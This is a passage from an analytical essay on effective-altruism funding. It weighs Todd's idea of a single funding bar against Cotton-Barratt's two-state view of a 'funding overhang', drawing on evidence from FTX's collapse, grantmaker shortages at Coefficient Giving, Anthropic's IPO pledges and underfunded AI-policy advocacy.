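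The two-year example suggests how Todd and Cotton-Barratt could describe the same situation so differently. As the pot grows from nothing to $30 million, every extra dollar pays for work this year. Beyond that, every extra dollar has to be saved for C. At $30 million, the overall value of another dollar falls from 12 to 8, an ordinary step down the list, but its value in new work this year falls from 12 to zero. Todd's continuum fits the overall value, and Cotton-Barratt's two states fit the value of spending more now.

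The value falls to zero suddenly because the example gives donors no way to buy more work this year. If higher pay brought in a few more people, the value would decline more gradually. Readers had debated whether returns drop off this sharply under Todd's 2021 article on small donors. When one commenter suggested that extra money might do little for charities that Open Philanthropy already supported, someone replied that there are "no sharp cut offs", because an organisation can nearly always find a use for 1% more money, and even if one can't, the returns across the whole community will be smooth. The first commenter accepted this for global health but not for research organisations that spend nearly everything on salaries and have already hired everyone they think worth hiring.

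The commenter's doubt seems reasonable for longtermist research. Adding up many organisations smooths the returns only if they run out of good candidates at different times, and those that recruit from the same small pool tend to run out together.

In his last comment in the thread, Cotton-Barratt said he didn't know whether Todd objected to treating the value of spending more now as zero, or only to treating the overall value of money as zero. Todd's statement that additional funding had been useful "at all points" is compatible with either objection, and Todd never answered in the thread.

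## What the disagreement turns on, and the evidence since 2022

Todd replied to Vaidehi Agarwalla's criticism of how 80,000 Hours communicates. They disagreed about whether the charity's simple messages do harm, and who should be held responsible for it. Todd's disagreement with Cotton-Barratt depends more on the factual question of whether a sudden increase in money pays for more work straight away. Since 2022 the movement has lost one of its two largest sources of money and gained the prospect of a much larger one, so there is now some evidence on both disagreements.

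### Whether the phrase misled people

Agarwalla complained that 80,000 Hours gives a mass audience specific advice that suits only a few readers, such as those who could become researchers or grantmakers, and that when it later corrects the message, it often doesn't acknowledge that its own earlier article helped cause the problem. Agarwalla gave four examples.

| Idea | Early message | Later correction |
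|---|---|---|
| Earning to give | Why and how to do it | Only a small proportion of people should do it long term |
| Management consulting | A way to build skills and earn to give | Consider policy, startups and the charity's priority careers before committing |
| Talent gaps | Focus on these more than on funding gaps | Think twice before using the term |
| Funding overhang | Money has grown faster than the number of people | Stop using the phrase |

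Todd replied that he found it hard to predict how people would misunderstand his articles. He asked whether he should publish half as often and check more, or keep publishing at the same rate and clear up misunderstandings in follow-ups. But he denied hiding his own part. His post said he used to use the phrase, and he thought he had been "pretty explicit" about his contribution in the other three cases. He called earning to give the earliest and most damaging of the four, but doubted that "funding overhang" had kept anyone from the right career. He added that 80,000 Hours had not retracted the large majority of its key positions in this way.

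Neither of them offered evidence about readers. The clearest case of someone acting on the idea comes from Claire Zabel's account of the house near Oxford, but Zabel was a funder deciding how freely to spend, not a reader choosing a career.

Some people do seem to have changed careers because money was plentiful. In 2026 a forum commenter recalled that many people earning to give quit to start AI safety organisations when FTX's money appeared, and that the money was gone a few months later. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds made costly decisions that were hard to reverse. If that is even roughly right, the excitement about money did more damage than Todd could have known in July 2022.

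The phrase probably wasn't to blame, though. Anyone who heard in early 2022 that the bar for funding had fallen would have drawn the same conclusion. These people were let down because they expected the money to last, and Todd had predicted in 2021 that the overhang would continue for at least five more years.

The belief that grants were easy to get had other causes. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from December 2025, quotes an April 2022 warning from a member called CitizenTen. CitizenTen had seen people boasting online that they could get a grant just by pretending to care about a cause, and blamed conspicuous offers such as a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions.

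Agarwalla's complaint came up again in May 2026, when Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published a recruitment post titled *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A commenter objected that such posts lead thousands of capable people to work hard on applications, and that the organisation then rejects them all. Muehlhauser replied that some of the jobs suited recent graduates and named four colleagues as examples. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

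80,000 Hours seems to have learned from these episodes. Its career review *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) strongly recommends the job, but warns in the opening summary that applicants will struggle unless they already know AI safety well and have a solid work history. Readers of the earlier articles often didn't get such a warning until years later.

### What the loss of FTX did to the bar

FTX's new foundation paid for tens of millions of dollars of new work within months. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records, counted $139.5 million of longtermist grants in roughly the first eight months of 2022, $97 million of it from FTX. FTX's true share was lower, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants with a delay. Only about $20 million of the FTX money went to AI, in 76 grants, and the rest went to biosecurity and a wide range of other projects.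 Cotton-Barratt had said only that *some* key work was barely short of money, and the spread of these grants suggests that the qualification mattered.

As FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its bar for longtermist grants. Its own assets had fallen that year, and more projects would be seeking money from it as the longtermist community grew and projects that had relied on FTX looked elsewhere. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for what it hoped would be about a month while it worked out how far to raise the bar. It admitted that it had no "crisp formalization" of the bar, only guidance to its staff on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

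Apart from the missing number, this is very close to Todd's account. Expected resources fell, the list of projects grew, and the bar for funding rose.

It is harder to reconcile with Cotton-Barratt's two states. In July he had thought that a lack of money was holding back very little longtermist work. Four months later the largest funder expected to turn down projects it would previously have supported, although it still planned to spend billions on these causes over the coming decades. He had allowed for an overhang ending while large sums remained unspent. But if the failure of one donor can end an overhang within days, knowing that one exists today doesn't help much in choosing a career that will last for decades.

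Commenters on the announcement disagreed about how much the bar for funding should rise. One argued that the people, the ideas and the ability to assess them had not changed, so extra money had suddenly become unusually valuable. Another thought that if the movement was likely to produce more billionaires, funders could justify spending as much as in 2022, or more.

The first of these commenters also suggested that a funder who can predict a lower bar should lower it now. Suppose the bar is 8 units of good per dollar this year and everyone expects it to be 5 next year. A dollar moved from next year's budget to this year's does 8 units of good instead of 5, so funders should keep moving money to this year until the two bars are equal. After that, only surprises should change the bar, which is what Todd meant when he said it depends on expectations. FTX's collapse was a surprise, unlike the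 arrival of the next fortune.

### What more grantmakers achieved

By the end of 2024, some AI safety groups needed more money, and their largest funder didn't have enough staff. Todd described this that December in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, on Open Philanthropy's advice. The foundation had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including the work of many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds could be sentient.

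Todd guessed that many groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and estimated that they had faced "a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher" in the recent round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give away $5–15 million in that round, but gave over $19 million and still didn't fill all the funding gaps. Todd also thought Open Philanthropy was so short of staff that it could easily miss new organisations needing less than $250,000, which smaller donors could find and support first.

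He still used his own terms, but he now described several bars instead of the single one in his 2022 post. He was also urging donors to act on a difference of 1.5 to 3 times, although he had written in 2022 that a factor of 2 wouldn't change many decisions. The two positions are compatible if a donor can switch between charities much more easily than a worker can switch careers.

Jake Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, reported that the organization's technical AI safety team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Over the same period, its staff had tripled to three people investigating grants. The team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, so it was funding roughly three times as many excellent projects and three times as many borderline ones.

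Moving down a fixed list would not produce this result. In a later forum comment, Todd recalled that leaders of the movement's organisations typically expected ten times the resources to do about three times as much good, mainly because the best opportunities get used up. At that rate, increasing grants from $40 million to $140 million would cut the good done per dollar by nearly half. The leaders were thinking of much broader growth than one team's, but the contrast is still large.

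Mendel's explanation is that grantmakers spend much of their time creating proposals, either by describing research they would like to fund or by persuading researchers to attempt something bigger. Jason Gross, for example, asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1 million to try something more ambitious, and they later founded a company that works on mathematically verifying software. In Todd's terms, the new staff added projects near the top of the list as fast as the new grants funded the ones already there.

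Cotton-Barratt's picture fits the hiring better. When Mendel got the offer, there were no other candidates left, so turning it down would have meant one fewer grantmaker. There was unspent money, and each new grantmaker helped spend more of it without taking it from anyone else. Mendel didn't want to lower the hiring standard much, for fear of long-term harm. The same reluctance explains how the shortage Cotton-Barratt describes persists when there is plenty of money for salaries.

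The evidence may be biased, because Mendel was recruiting and the team was judging its own grants. The figures also cover only what happens when people arrive and the money is already there. Evidence of what happens when money arrives first has to come from 2026.

### The argument about grantmakers in 2026

Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. If the organisation hired one person fewer, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

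A commenter who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund couldn't see how this was possible, and named five organisations that they thought could usefully absorb another $10 million right away. The fund takes on temporary grantmakers who study the field for a month or two and then give away millions. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

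Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Its uses for more money might do some good but fall below Coefficient Giving's "ROI bar", the return it requires from a grant. Or Coefficient Giving's staff might not have time to assess the group soon, or to reassess it if they funded it recently. He also said that much of the new staff's time would go into planning and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

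Todd's ranking explains the groups below the bar. The queue fits Cotton-Barratt's explanation better, except that workers with good projects are ready to start and need someone to connect them with the money. A donor who can judge projects independently can therefore pay for more work immediately, even while billions sit unspent elsewhere. Neither explanation fits the groups that want other donors, because they care where their money comes from.

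Coefficient Giving then showed that the queue could move faster. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, a wider area than Mendel's team covers. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

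It managed this partly by hiring and partly by changing how it worked. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It also made much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and encouraged existing grantees to spend more on computing and salaries. Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main obstacle to doing more.

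So the shortage of grantmakers was real but less rigid than it looked, because the amount one person can give away depends on how carefully that person checks each grant. Todd and his readers debated the same question of elasticity in 2021, when they asked how many more workers higher pay would attract. Grant commitments also take time to turn into work. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, but it has to hire people before it can use most of that. Unlike Mendel, Coefficient Giving did not say whether impact per dollar had fallen.

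Usage has largely shifted as Todd wanted. Coefficient Giving writes of grants "clearly above our bar", and Muehlhauser of an "ROI bar". Mendel and Muehlhauser speak of a bottleneck where people used to speak of a "funding overhang". That word at least names what is scarce, as Todd recommended in his reply to Cotton-Barratt.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is well over twice Todd's 2021 estimate of what all donors had committed to the movement's causes. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund.

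Nobody knows how much of this will go to causes that effective altruists support, and the founders' pledges don't legally bind them. The pledges' value also depends on one company. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at $37.8 billion. Their value has roughly tripled since then and could fall as quickly. However, charities don't face the risk of clawbacks that they did with FTX. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that employees had made from legitimately earned shares.

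We can't yet tell from the flotation whether sudden money buys more work, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. But people had started to act on the expectation of new money a year earlier. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued that donations would probably go much further in the next few months than in a few years, and planned to give more that year. Coefficient Giving cited the possible wave of new money as one reason for expanding in 2026, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. Both were bringing spending forward because they expected a lower bar later, as Todd's account recommends. Coefficient Giving's reason also supports Cotton-Barratt's view, because it assumes that too few organisations would be ready if the money arrived all at once in 2028.

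*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 forum post, models how large the mismatch could become. In its model, donors want to give $6.84 billion to AI safety in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. The yearly gap adds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and from 2033 the field can absorb everything on offer. The post calls this a "backlog", but it is a funding overhang in Cotton-Barratt's sense, and it is temporary, as he expected.

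The estimate of what the field can absorb already looks low. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more in 2026 than the model's figure for the whole field in 2028. The model may define AI safety more narrowly, since its figure for 2025 is $220 million and Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million that year. Even so, a growth rate that is slightly too low for a few years would account for much of the $20 billion.

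### Why political advocacy is still short of money

Some work has stayed short of money throughout. The forum post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* (2026) accepts that AI safety research has more money than grantmakers can easily place, but argues that political advocacy does not. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group that can lobby freely spent $310,000.

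The reason is partly legal. Americans can deduct gifts to ordinary charities (501(c)(3) organisations) from their taxable income, but the law limits how much these charities may lobby. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without that limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Most existing money for AI safety is of the deductible kind, according to *we need unhobbled donors* (2026), and large funders are unlikely to fill the gap. Foundations such as Good Ventures can't contribute to political campaigns. A billion dollars in a foundation therefore does little to lower the bar for funding this work.

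The comparison with industry spending makes the gap look large, but it doesn't show what another dollar of advocacy would achieve, which is what Todd's bar measures. Not all political money is scarce, either. Transformer reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. Advocates who want to criticise Anthropic may not be able to count on its money, so the flotation may change very little for them.
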